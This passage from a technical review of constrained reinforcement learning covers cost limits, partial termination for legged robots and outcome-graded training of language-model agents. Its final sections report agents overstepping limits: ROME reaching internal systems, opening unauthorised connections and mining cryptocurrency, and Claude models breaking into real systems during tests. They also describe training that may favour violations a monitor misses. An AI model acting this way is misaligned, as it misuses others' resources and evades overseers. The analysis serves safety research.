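A neural network changes more gradually than this, but Zhang and colleagues saw similar swings in their experiments. They also found that raising the multiplier's learning rate could badly damage performance, and they recommend keeping it much lower than the policy's. The more recent *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) includes a proof for a similar update with a capped multiplier. If the multiplier stays below the cap, the average measured cost over many updates ends up at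 or below the budget. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that any one policy or episode meets the budget.

The multipliers are harder to tune when there are several limits. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) attributes this to the way Lagrangian methods add all the weighted costs into one number. The corrections for two limits can then partly cancel, or reinforce each other and destabilise training. Lim and Yoo's method instead calculates each policy update from the separate effects of the limits. They tested it on a ball, a car and a drone that had to follow a circle while staying inside a boundary and below a speed limit. It met both limits with all three, while Lagrangian versions of PPO didn't reliably follow the circle.

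### Limits that hold in every state

The natural limit on expected cost for serious harm is zero, but this kind of constraint works worst when the limit is that low. Zhang and colleagues observe that when the limit d is close to 0, the agent often either fails to improve or still ends up with a cost above zero. An episode can last thousands of steps, and one bad step is enough to exceed a limit of zero. The episode's total cost also gives the learner little help in finding which action caused the harm.

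When d is 0, the measured cost can never be below the limit, so the multiplier λ can only rise or stay the same. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to avoid the zone, but noise in its steering carries it in for one step on every tenth trip. At five trips per shift, its average cost is 0.5, and each update adds 0.005 to λ. After about 20,000 updates, λ is 100, the expected penalty for a trip is 10, and the robot gains nothing by making deliveries. Lim and Yoo state the condition that theory commonly requires here, which is that some policy must have a cost strictly below the limit. No policy can meet that condition at d = 0 when costs can't be negative.

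One alternative is to limit the expected cost of each step separately. The robot could then no longer offset a bad shift with several good ones. But a limit on the current step alone comes too late for a car that is already going too fast to stop. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the future cost at every state the agent visits:

Q_c(s, a) ≤ δ

Here Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted cost from state s onwards after taking action a. When the robot is about to cross the playground, the three forbidden steps alone have a discounted cost of about 3. The researchers set δ to 0.1, so this limit rules out the shortcut on every shift, however carefully the robot has behaved until then.

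The limit still allows some risk. With γ = 0.99, an agent that commits violations at random on one step in a thousand has a future cost of 0.1, which just meets the limit. The limit also allows a 10 percent chance of a violation on the current step if no violations can follow.

The experiments compared several algorithms on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Two of the algorithms differ mainly in how they apply the limit on future cost. One uses a single multiplier for all states, so it limits future cost only on average across them. The other, Feasible Actor-Critic, trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state. When a four-legged robot had to stay under a speed limit, the single-multiplier algorithm's final policies exceeded it on 27 percent of steps, and Feasible Actor-Critic's did so on 1.1 percent. In a driving task, the figures were 1.9 and 0.7 percent.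 On a drone-flying task, Feasible Actor-Critic did slightly worse, with 6.3 percent against 5.8.

The researchers' own method, Unrolling Safety Layer, corrects actions while the agent is acting. The policy proposes an action, and the program adjusts it up to 20 times in the direction that lowers the predicted future cost. With the final policies, violations occurred on 0.63 percent of steps in the speed-limit task, fewer than with Feasible Actor-Critic, and on 0.85 percent in the driving task, slightly more than with Feasible Actor-Critic. Without the correction, the rate in the speed-limit task was 5 percent. The method takes about five times as long to choose an action, though it could still make 400 decisions a second on the researchers' computer.

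Even a rate of 0.85 percent means eight or nine unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The limit is meant to hold in every state, but a neural network estimates the future cost, and the agent can break the limit wherever that estimate is too low.

### Acting before the budget runs out

Many penalty methods for constrained problems do nothing until the expected cost exceeds the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes training unstable near the limit. Their method, IP3O, also gives the agent a small incentive to stay below it. If x is the expected cost minus the limit, the method subtracts η times the following amount from the training objective, where η is now a fixed weight:

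x if x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

Above the limit, this is an ordinary penalty. Below it, the amount is negative and acts as a bonus of at most ηα. With α = 0.5, an agent one unit under the limit gets about 86 percent of the maximum bonus, so going further can add only the remaining 14 percent. This cap keeps the agent from abandoning the task just to be safer.

According to a theorem in the paper, the new objective has the same solution as the constrained problem if η is large enough. That seems slightly wrong, because with such an η, the bonus for reducing cost just below the limit is larger than the reward the agent gives up. For the delivery robot with η = 2 and α = 0.5, the best policy would spend about 8.6 steps in the zone on average instead of the permitted 9, a small difference in the safe direction. Unlike a fixed penalty per step, the curved penalty also makes one average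 cost better than all others, so the robot no longer has to choose between the extremes.

The incentive has to be strong enough. Hazra and colleagues set a cost limit of 25 in all their main tests. With α = 0.5, simulated robots running under a speed limit stayed within the cost limit and earned more reward than robots trained with other methods that also met it. In navigation tasks with α = 0.1, the agents earned high returns but often exceeded the cost limit. The designer therefore still has to tune a number that trades reward against safety, which stating a limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

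Simsir and colleagues instead try to make the agent notice danger earlier. Their method learns a reachability value, which predicts how soon the agent will next break a rule:

V(s) = E[γ_c^τ]

Here τ is the number of steps until the first violation, γ_c is a discount factor, and the term is zero if the episode ends without a violation. With γ_c = 0.9, a state from which the robot will certainly enter the zone in two steps has a value of 0.81. The method subtracts a multiple of the next state's value from the reward, so the robot is penalized as it approaches the zone. This resembles the fear penalty of Lipton and colleagues, except that the method uses a multiplier to adjust the penalty's strength and keep the total cost near a budget.

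The budget has to use the real costs, because the reachability value is the same whether the robot stays in the zone for three steps or thirty. The value also depends on the current policy, so a high value may only mean that the agent is currently driving badly. Some earlier reachability methods instead tried to identify the states from which an agent can still avoid a violation.

The researchers tested the method on ten tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and six training runs each. On two circle-following tasks, it had a higher return and a lower cost than every method they compared it with. Other methods did better on two of the speed-limit tasks. In one navigation task, a version that penalized only actual violations had a higher return but consistently exceeded the budget, while the full method kept the cost close to it. This supports penalizing the agent as it approaches a hazard, at least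 where it can detect the hazard before reaching it.

### When an early ending hides the cost

A limit on total cost constrains the agent only if episodes last long enough for costs to add up past the limit. Suppose the delivery robot's shift ends on its first step in the forbidden zone. Its total cost per shift is then at most 1, so it meets a budget of 9 even if it enters the zone on every shift. The multiplier falls to zero, and only the lost deliveries discourage the robot from going in.

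An agent can also reduce its total cost by ending the episode. The algorithms of Zhang and colleagues and of Simsir and colleagues both count no cost after termination, just as ordinary learners count no reward after it. Suppose λ is 2, and the robot expects to earn 10 more points and spend 6 more steps in the zone. Continuing is worth 10 − 2 × 6 = −2, so the robot does better by tipping itself over, if that ends the shift and adds no cost. A large penalty for violations thus recreates the incentive to crash that negative rewards gave the car in the earlier example.

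A limit on the total cost of an episode is easier to interpret when every episode has the same length. Hazra and colleagues used navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Every episode in these tasks lasts 1,000 steps, so if each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit of 25 always allows 2.5 percent of the steps to be unsafe. They also used speed-limit tasks, in which episodes vary in length. If a fall ends the episode, a robot that falls after 20 steps stays under the limit of 25 even if it was speeding at every step.

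MetaDrive lets designers set the reward, the cost and when an episode ends separately. By default, a crash ends the episode and has a cost of 1. In SafeMetaDriveEnv, the version for safety research, the car continues after hitting a vehicle or an object. According to the documentation, these roads are extremely dangerous, and ending episodes too often would make training too hard. SafeMetaDriveEnv can record several collisions in one episode, while the default version records only the first.

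The separate settings can also be inconsistent. The documentation lists a cost of 1 for hitting a person, but the default cost function it shows checks only for leaving the road and for hitting vehicles or objects. With that code, hitting a pedestrian could end the episode but record a cost of zero.

OmniGibson caps contact in each episode instead of limiting the average across episodes. The robot can touch things for 500 steps without consequence, and the next contact ends the episode. No single episode can go far over the limit, which a limit on the average can't ensure. But a count of the episodes that ended this way would not show whether a robot had 400 steps of contact or none.

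Dividing the cost by the episode's length, as Zhang and colleagues do, corrects for some of these differences but can also reverse a ranking. A car that crashes at step 50 with a cost of 1 has a lower total than one that drives for 1,000 steps and touches the line ten times, but it has a higher rate, 2 percent against 1 percent. Neither number shows that only the first car crashed, so a fair comparison also needs the share of episodes that ended in failure.

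Lim and Yoo keep episode length fixed in their walking tasks. When a robot falls, the simulator holds its state and reward constant until the episode's scheduled end, so that falling can't shorten the period over which costs add up. Two of the costs apply whenever the robot is tilted too far or its body is too low, so a fallen robot presumably keeps incurring them. In a 500-step episode, a fall at step 50 would then add about 450 steps of cost, and a fall at step 490 only about 10. The fixed length removes the advantage of falling early, but it makes the measured harm of a fall depend mostly on when it happens.

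Freezing the reward can also weaken the incentive to stay upright. In these tasks, the robot loses reward for straying from a commanded speed. If it falls when its speed is almost right, it keeps receiving that high reward for the rest of the episode, and only the cost limits discourage falling.

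## Cutting future reward without stopping the episode

Partial termination keeps the simulator running after a violation but makes later rewards count for less. It is a compromise between ending the episode and letting it continue with full rewards.

The usual learning target multiplies the value of the next state by γ(1 − d), where d is either 0 or 1. Partial termination replaces d with δ (delta), which can take any value from 0 to 1. Here δ is the chance that the episode ends at this step, and 1 − δ is the share of the future that survives. In most versions the current reward shrinks too:

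y = (1 − δ)(r + γV(s′))

In the earlier car example, the target is 80.2 without a violation, 64.2 if δ = 0.2, and zero if δ = 1.

Multiplying future reward by 0.8 gives the same target on average as randomly dropping that reward in one case out of five, but with less noise. The agent also keeps collecting experience after the violation, so it can learn how to recover.

The reductions from repeated violations compound. If δ = 0.2 on five steps in a row, future reward is multiplied by 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so a future reward of 40 falls to about 13.

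The loss from a violation is proportional to the value of the agent's future reward. At δ = 0.2, the agent loses 16 points if that value is 80 and 2 points if it is 10. Doubling every reward also doubles this loss, so the agent's choice stays the same. By contrast, the fixed penalty that kept the delivery robot out of the playground became too small when deliveries doubled in value.

### From a broken limit to a value of δ

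In *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) used partial termination to train a four-legged robot under more than 60 limits. Each limit has a function cᵢ that is positive only when the robot exceeds that limit. For a motor with a torque limit of 3 newton metres, cᵢ is the torque minus 3.

The program takes the size of each violation, cᵢ⁺ = max(0, cᵢ), and divides it by cᵢᵐᵃˣ, a running average of the largest violation of that limit in recent batches of training data. It caps the result at 1 and multiplies it by pᵢᵐᵃˣ, the highest δ that this limit can produce. The largest result across all the limits becomes δ:

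δ = maxᵢ pᵢᵐᵃˣ × min(cᵢ⁺ / cᵢᵐᵃˣ, 1)

Suppose a motor applies 3.5 newton metres, which is 0.5 over its limit, the largest recent excess is 1, and pᵢᵐᵃˣ is 0.25. If no other limit gives a higher number, δ is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Hard limits, which cover knee and body collisions and heavy foot impacts, have a pᵢᵐᵃˣ of 1. The other limits are soft, and their pᵢᵐᵃˣ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 over training. The robot can therefore explore at first but must respect the limits more closely later.

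The program then multiplies each reward by 1 − δ and gives the learning algorithm δ in place of the *done* flag. One sentence in the paper describes the rewards as multiplied by δ, but the objective and the algorithm both use 1 − δ. The rest of PPO stays almost the same, and it needs no extra network to estimate costs.

Dividing by the largest recent violation means that small violations still produce a noticeable δ as the robot improves. But it also means δ doesn't measure physical danger. An excess of 0.5 newton metres gives a δ of 0.125 when the largest recent excess is 1, but 0.25 when the largest is 0.5. After one extreme violation, ordinary violations produce a smaller δ.

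The scaling also weakens the hard limits. If a foot exceeds its force limit by half the largest recent excess, δ is only 0.5. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) state in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* that any violation of a hard limit removes all later reward. Under the formula, this is true only for violations at least as large as the recent maximum and for binary events such as collisions.

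They also point out that taking the maximum means several simultaneous violations incur no more penalty than the worst one alone. A robot already well over its speed limit can exceed a torque limit by a smaller scaled amount with no further penalty.

### Robots trained with CaT

Chane-Sane and colleagues first trained a simulated robot to walk on flat ground, with four training runs per method. With CaT, the robot earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time. With the researchers' reimplementation of a penalty method for constrained learning, it earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8 percent of the time.

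Robots earned no reward in two stricter versions, one that ended all future reward at any violation and one that treated every limit as hard. The researchers suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never gets a reward to learn from. With γ = 0.99, an agent without violations effectively looks about 100 steps ahead. A constant δ of 0.05 shortens this to about 17 steps and a constant 0.25 to about 4, while at δ = 1 the agent doesn't look ahead at all. This shortening may also be why starting with a small pᵢᵐᵃˣ helps.

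They then tested the controllers on the real robot, Solo-12, with ten attempts at each obstacle for each of four training runs. Cameras in the room tracked the robot's position to provide the controller with the shape of the ground.

| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for following the commanded speed | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
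| Commanded speed as a limit | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Style limits active everywhere | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

The first version often didn't try to climb the stairs sideways. The second also counted failing to follow the commanded speed as a violation, so not trying reduced future reward. It succeeded more often but also exceeded the torque limit more often. The last row shows the effect of applying style limits on rough terrain. Limits such as keeping the body level make sense on flat ground, but a robot can't climb a platform without tilting. The other two versions switched these limits off on rough terrain.

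*SoloParkour* (2024) also used this method, in an algorithm that reuses old experience. Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues first trained a policy that could read the terrain directly from the simulator, then used its recorded experience to help train another policy that saw only images from a depth camera. Their program stores the size of each violation and recalculates δ whenever it reuses a step, because the scaling and pᵢᵐᵃˣ change during training. It also takes the square root of each violation before calculating δ, so a violation at 1 percent of the recent maximum counts as roughly 10 percent, which makes δ less sensitive to extreme values.

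The real robot climbed a 40-centimetre step in 85 percent of trials, jumped a 35-centimetre gap in 70 percent, and crawled under an obstacle in all of them, over two training runs with ten trials each. On most simulated courses, it exceeded the examined torque limits less than 4 percent of the time. Without CaT in the second stage, the robot got further along the courses but broke the limits much more. The violation figures cover only successful runs, so they exclude any violations in runs where a robot fell or got stuck.

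Partial termination only helps with limits that someone has specified as constraints. The real robot stayed within its motor limits but probably exceeded what its batteries could supply, a limit that neither the simulator nor the constraints included. The researchers think this damaged the batteries during the study.

### Negative rewards make violations pay

If future reward is negative, cutting it helps the agent. With δ = 0.2, breaking the rule for five steps changes a future reward of −40 to about −13, a gain of about 27 points. This is a milder form of the car's incentive to crash under negative step rewards.

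*CaT* therefore assumes that rewards are never negative. The paper doesn't consider this a real restriction, since any reward with a lower bound can be made positive, presumably by adding a constant. But the constant changes how cautious the agent is. Suppose a safe action leads to a return of 40, while an unsafe one would lead to 45 but has a δ of 0.1. The unsafe action is then worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the agent prefers it. Adding 0.5 to every reward raises both returns by 50 at γ = 0.99. The safe action is now worth 90 and the unsafe one 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, so the agent prefers the safe one.

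*SoloParkour* adds 0.5 to the reward at each step, then replaces any total that is still negative with zero. Raising negative totals to zero discards information, because a step that would have scored −0.2 and one that would have scored −2 both score 0.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues argue for the stricter rule that every term in the reward must be non-negative. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach target positions on lunar terrain. Designers usually subtract a penalty for using power, but multiplying the whole reward by 1 − δ shrinks that penalty too. If a step earns 1 for the task and loses 0.6 for power, a δ of 0.25 reduces the power penalty to 0.45. Movements that break the torque limit also tend to use a lot of power, so the penalty is reduced when the robot is likely to be using the most power. The researchers instead reward low power use with exp(−ψ/μ), where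 ψ is the power and μ sets the scale. This reward is 1 at zero power and falls towards 0 as power use rises.

The rule seems stricter than necessary. In the example, the violation still lowers the step's total reward from 0.4 to 0.3, and as long as the total isn't negative in any state, the cut itself can't help the agent. A positive reward for low power also doesn't fully solve the problem, because 1 − δ shrinks that reward too. At δ = 1, the robot again has no reason to save power on that step. The rule's advantage is that a designer can check the sign of each term separately, whereas the sign of the total may depend on the situation.

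The experiments compared policies trained with different sets of limits, so they don't test this rule. In 5,000 simulated episodes on easy terrain, the robot trained with all the limits never broke a hard limit. It exceeded the knee torque limit 0.006 percent of the time, compared with 13.9 percent for a robot trained without soft limits.

The robot still broke the speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.6 percent of the time. The farthest targets were 2.5 metres away and episodes lasted ten seconds, so the robot had to move at the limit throughout to reach those targets in time. The researchers regard such violations as intended behaviour under a soft limit, which lets the robot give up some future reward to finish the task.

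### Learning when an observer will lose patience

In CaT, the designer writes the formula for δ. A passenger who stops a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable has no such formula, and the car observes only that the trip ended. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) develops a way to estimate δ from such endings. Unlike in CaT, the episode actually ends, and the agent learns to expect this.

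They assume that each action has a hidden cost to the observer. If C is the total so far and b is the observer's tolerance, the chance of ending at the current step is

δ = 1 / (1 + exp(b − C))

With b = 4, the chance is about 2 percent when C is 0, 12 percent when C is 2, and 50 percent when C is 4. Costs can also be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

The agent learns the costs from every step, including those after which the observer did nothing, and labels each step by whether the episode ended there. The program trains three neural networks to estimate the cost of each action, so that the summed costs predict when episodes end. It then adds up the lowest estimate for each recent action, which encourages the agent to try actions it knows little about. The agent observes this total along with the road, because the best move may differ when the passenger is about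 to lose patience.

The learned δ then gives a discount factor that changes from step to step. The target for an ordinary step is

y = r + (1 − δ)V(s′, C′)

where C′ is the updated total. Unlike in CaT, the agent keeps the current reward in full. A program also has to avoid counting the same risk twice. If δ is 0.1 and the learner both applies this discount and sets the future to zero when an episode actually ends, the average target keeps only 81 percent of the future instead of 90.

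The researchers tested this in Backseat Driver, a game in which a car earns reward by overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins, but the agent had to infer this from the endings. Over five training runs, the method earned an average of 8.7. An agent that ignored the endings earned 5.3, and one that received a fixed penalty at each ending earned 5.9. The paper describes this as doubling the reward of the best alternative, but 8.7 is only about 47% higher than 5.9. Without the changing discount factor, the method earned 6.9.

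In another version, five people marked when they would have stopped the car, and a model trained on 512 such endings then replaced the passenger. The method scored 8.3, compared with 7.4 for the fixed penalty. Also subtracting the estimated cost at every step raised the score to 11.8, but in the coin version it lowered the score from 8.7 to 6.

These scores measure the driving reward, not the passenger's comfort. The simulated passenger also forgot mistakes after 30 of the agent's decisions, so the agent had a reason to space its mistakes out. This incentive is undesirable if the hidden cost represents danger rather than discomfort.

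### Survival as a function of total violation

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, returned to episodes that run on after a violation and asked what constrained problem partial termination solves. If c is the sum of all violations on a step, the surviving share is

1 − δ = exp(−λc)

where λ controls how severe the cut is. With λ = 0.2, a violation of 1 leaves 82 percent of the future. Five such violations leave exp(−1), or about 37 percent, the same as one violation of 5. Unlike CaT's maximum, this formula makes each additional violation reduce the future further.

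They show that the method can solve a problem with a constraint on the probability of survival, where survival means reaching a randomly chosen future step without a virtual ending. For a fixed multiplier η, enforcing the constraint is equivalent to adding η to every reward. The constant that *SoloParkour* added to keep its rewards positive plays the role of η, so it also rewards the agent for surviving.

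Requiring a minimum level of survival doesn't limit total harm. Suppose a robot has no violations on nine shifts out of ten and a total violation of 20 on the tenth. With λ = 0.2 and no discounting, its average survival is about 90.2 percent. If the total violation on the bad shift is 2,000 instead, average survival falls only to 90 percent, while the average cost rises from 2 to 200. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the cost can grow without bound while survival stays the same.

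Two algorithms, AS-SAC and VT-MPO, differ in what a virtual ending cuts. AS-SAC builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which rewards varied actions in addition to the task reward, and a virtual ending cuts both rewards. VT-MPO builds on Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation (MPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. In VT-MPO, a virtual ending cuts only the task reward, and the limit on policy updates still applies in full. Both algorithms can reuse old experience by recalculating the survival factor from stored violations.

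The main test was making simulated human bodies walk, the most complex of which had 90 muscles. The limits covered speed, muscle use, joint torque and the force of each footfall. The reward was 1 minus effort, so it already included a constant for survival, and the researchers didn't need to adjust a multiplier during training.

The measure of human-likeness was the share of the walking cycle that stayed close to recorded human walking. On the 90-muscle body, VT-MPO scored 62.9 percent, roughly matching the 64.6 percent of an earlier method that changes its reward weights during training. VT-MPO reached its best result after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the earlier method, and its training was steadier over the three runs. AS-SAC sometimes produced more human-like walking, scoring nearly 90 percent on the simplest body, but its results varied more between runs.

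On eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, both algorithms greatly reduced violations compared with ordinary MPO while earning competitive rewards. These tasks limit the total cost, and survival was not always a good substitute for that limit. In one driving task, AS-SAC with a fixed λ either exceeded the cost limit of 25 or lost most of its reward. In a navigation task, neither algorithm met the limit after a million steps. After three million, AS-SAC's cost averaged 23.3, but the spread between runs was 11.4.

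### Driving scores that multiply progress

Some driving rewards also multiply by a factor for violations, but the effect depends on what the factor applies to. In *CaRL* (2025), the reward at each step is

rₜ = RCₜ × Πpₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route completed on step t, Πpₜ is the product of the penalty factors, and T is a terminal penalty. A factor of 0.5 halves the progress reward for the current step and does not change later rewards. A score could also apply the factor to progress over the whole route, including the part before the violation.

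Suppose a route is worth 100 points without discounting, and the car makes 0.1 points of progress per step. It commits one violation, which lasts one step and has a factor of 0.5.

| What the factor reduces | Total if the violation comes after 30 points | Total if it comes after 90 points |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on that step | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| Progress on that step and afterwards | 65 | 95 |
| Progress on the whole route | 50 | 50 |

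Reducing the current step's reward by a factor works like a penalty for each step of violation, except that it has no effect when the car is standing still, because the car earns no reward for progress then. A car that stops across a pedestrian crossing would therefore go unpenalized while it stays there.

When a violation reduces the score for the whole route by a factor, the car may do best to stop early. If it has 90 points and the chance of a violation on the last stretch is above 20 percent, continuing lowers its expected score. Partial termination doesn't create this incentive when rewards are positive, because the agent keeps the reward it has already received.

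*CaRL* also ends the episode for six infractions. Collisions and running a red light have a terminal penalty of 1. There is no terminal penalty for leaving the road, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, or standing still for more than 90 seconds, so the car loses only the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route. If progress is measured in percentage points, as the definition suggests, a car with 2 percent of the route left loses at most 2 points for running a stop sign and 3 for a collision.

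### When to use a separate cost instead

Partial termination suits a machine with many limits that should hold at every step, such as limits on motor torque or joint speed. Unlike some Lagrangian methods, it doesn't require the designer to train a cost network or adjust a multiplier for each limit. It is a good choice when violations are recoverable, the simulator still behaves realistically after them, and the total reward is never negative.

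A separate cost is better than partial termination when the total matters, as with fuel use or radiation exposure, or when harm late in the episode is as serious as harm at the start. If the episode has a real end, partial termination penalizes late violations only lightly, because little future reward remains to cut.

The delivery robot could exploit this. Suppose each step in the playground has a δ of 0.03. Taking all seven shortcuts then earns 49.4 points, less than the 50 from the permitted route. But the robot can earn 52 by making two deliveries by the permitted route and then four through the playground. With a separate cost, all 12 steps in the playground would count equally, whenever they happened.

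The reduced return also hides how much the agent violated the rules. A return of 13 could come from a safe robot that does little or from a capable one that broke its limits and kept a third of its reward. Designers therefore need to record the original reward and the violations separately, including the size of each violation and the share of time the agent spent over a limit.

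## What language-model agents learn when only the final result is graded

The designs in the last two sections require measuring each violation as it happens, for example by reading a motor's torque or detecting a step inside a forbidden zone. Tool-using language models are usually trained without such measurements, and every action in a rollout gets the same reward, based on the final outcome.

### How a rollout ends

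*SWE-Master* (2026), a method for training agents to fix software bugs, records why each rollout stopped. The agent may have submitted its repair or run out of budget, which in training was 150 turns, 108,000 tokens of context or 90 minutes. The machine running the task may also have failed, which is unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

Software around the agent can also halt it. After its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) instead pauses the session and lets the user decide whether the agent should continue.

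A full context doesn't have to end the rollout either. *RECAP* (2026) describes context compaction, in which the agent summarises its work whenever the text passes a set length, then continues from the summary.

Running out of budget truncates the episode, but GRPO has no value estimate to bootstrap from, so the designer has to decide what reward to give unfinished work.

### Scoring unfinished work

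The simplest choice is to count a cut-off rollout as a failure. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO for mathematical reasoning, initially did this, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The researchers noticed that this penalised sound reasoning merely for being long. They then tried overlong filtering, which masks cut-off answers (leaves them out of the update). The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36 percent.

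*DAPO* later added a penalty for long answers. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises steadily to 1 at 20,480, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct answer that uses all 20,480 tokens scores 0, which is still better than a short wrong answer. Adding the penalty coincided with a further rise from 38 to 41 percent, but the researchers added their techniques one after another, so the gains might differ in another order.

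Later results on filtering are mixed. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that filtering helped when answers were limited to 8,000 tokens, but that training worked better without it at 32,000. This is likely because a short limit cuts off many good answers, while most answers that exceed a long limit have gone wrong. In an arithmetic puzzle task, *VL Norm* (2025) found that filtering produced the longest answers of the methods compared, probably because filtered answers carry no penalty.

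The missing penalty matters more for agents. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that overlong rollouts often come from an agent stuck in a loop. If the training program discards these rollouts, the agent is never penalized for looping and may loop more often as training goes on. Some projects still filter out rollouts that run too long. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks rollouts that exceed the turn or length limit or give no final answer, and *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) masks rollouts in which the agent's code runs too long.

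*SWE-Master* instead grades the code an agent has written when it runs out of budget. When these rollouts scored zero, they made up about 20 percent of the total early in training, and training eventually collapsed. The researchers tested the code these agents had left behind and found that it fixed the bug in 24.3 percent of cases. The agents had kept writing and rerunning tests without submitting. So roughly one in twenty of all rollouts had solved its task but scored zero.

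The program now submits whatever code exists at the cut-off and gives half the usual reward if it passes. *SWE-Master* runs four rollouts per problem and calculates each one's advantage as its reward minus the average of the other three. Suppose one of those three succeeded, so their average is ⅓. The fourth rollout has fixed the bug but reaches its limit before submitting:

| Treatment of the fourth rollout | Reward | Advantage |
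|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | 0 | −0.33 |
| Leave it out | none | no update |
| Submit its code at half reward | 0.5 | +0.17 |
| For comparison, the agent submits in time | 1 | +0.67 |

The same actions become less likely under the first rule and more likely under the third. The agent can see how many turns remain, like the grid agent with a visible clock, so it has a chance to submit in time. If a machine fails, the program masks the rollout, since neither rewarding nor penalizing the agent would make sense.

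Even without filtering, the tokens in a long failed rollout can receive a weaker penalty than those in a short one. The original GRPO gives every rollout the same total weight and divides it among the tokens, so each token in a failed rollout of 100,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 10,000. *SWE-Master* divides by a fixed constant instead of the rollout's length to remove this advantage of long failures.

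These rules concern finished and unfinished work, but they also affect what an agent learns from a violation. If an agent commits a violation and then runs out of turns, masking removes any penalty for it, and grading the leftover code may even reward it.

When a monitor halts a rollout, developers face the same choice between masking the rollout and scoring it zero. Masking it teaches the agent nothing about the violation. Scoring it zero discourages the violation, but an agent that does the same thing without setting off the monitor keeps its full reward. Training may therefore favour violations that the monitor misses. Anthropic says it modified its classifier for training environments to avoid encouraging evasion, but doesn't give details.

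### An unsafe command in a successful rollout

A driving simulator ends the episode at a crash because someone wrote a check for crashes. A command line has no such check, so whether the agent reads a file or deletes one, the computer returns some text and the next turn begins. If a rule forbids a command, the agent usually gets an error message and can try something else. In *SWE-Master*, for example, agents may not use two commands that display a project's history, since the history can reveal the solution. An agent that tries one gets a warning and continues. The reward formula has no term for the attempt, so a repair that passes the tests scores 1 whether or not the agent tried a forbidden command.

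An outcome reward can therefore reinforce a violation. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task. In five of them it takes a forbidden shortcut, such as using a password that it found in someone else's files, and three of these succeed. Of the five attempts without the shortcut, one succeeds. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.49, so GRPO gives each success an advantage of 1.22 and each failure −0.82. The average advantage is

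with the shortcut: (3 × 1.22 − 2 × 0.82) / 5 ≈ +0.41

without the shortcut: (1 × 1.22 − 4 × 0.82) / 5 ≈ −0.41

Training makes the shortcut more common, although no one wrote a reward for it. Training also makes the careful attempts less likely because they fail more often.

If the shortcut doesn't help, and each set of five has two successes, both averages are zero. A single success still reinforces any violation that came with it, but failures cancel this out over many rollouts. On average, the outcome reward then neither encourages nor discourages breaking the rule.

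### Unrequested acts during ROME's training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes violations of this seemingly useless kind by ROME, a language-model agent trained for programming and other tool use. During training, the agent tried to reach internal systems, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers found out after their servers' firewall reported a burst of security violations. They first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but the alerts recurred, and their times matched rollouts in which the agent was running code.

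ROME's reward is positive only if the result passes all the unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the code. A rollout that passed them would have earned full credit whatever else the agent had done. ROME's algorithm does divide a rollout into chunks, each usually ending in a tool call, and gives a chunk less credit the further it is from the end:

G = γᵏ × R

where k is the number of chunks remaining and R the final reward. With a γ of 0.95, say, an act 20 chunks before a successful ending gets 36 percent of the full credit. The discount makes the credit smaller, but an unsafe act in a successful rollout still gets positive credit.

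The matching times show where the traffic came from, but they don't explain why the agent produced it or show that the reward taught ROME to behave this way. *Let It Flow* states that neither the prompts nor the tasks called for these acts, and by the arithmetic above, an act that doesn't help with the task gets no consistent reinforcement. The paper calls the acts "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" seems too strong, since mining cryptocurrency doesn't help an agent pass a unit test.

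The case is better evidence of a gap in what the reward measures. The researchers report that they first learned of the violations from the firewall, not from their training curves. A reward based only on unit tests could have kept rising while the violations continued.

### Longer rollouts give more opportunities

An agent that works longer has more chances to break a rule. If the risk is one in a thousand on each turn and the turns are independent, a rollout of 100 turns contains a violation about 10 percent of the time, and one of 1,000 turns about 63 percent.

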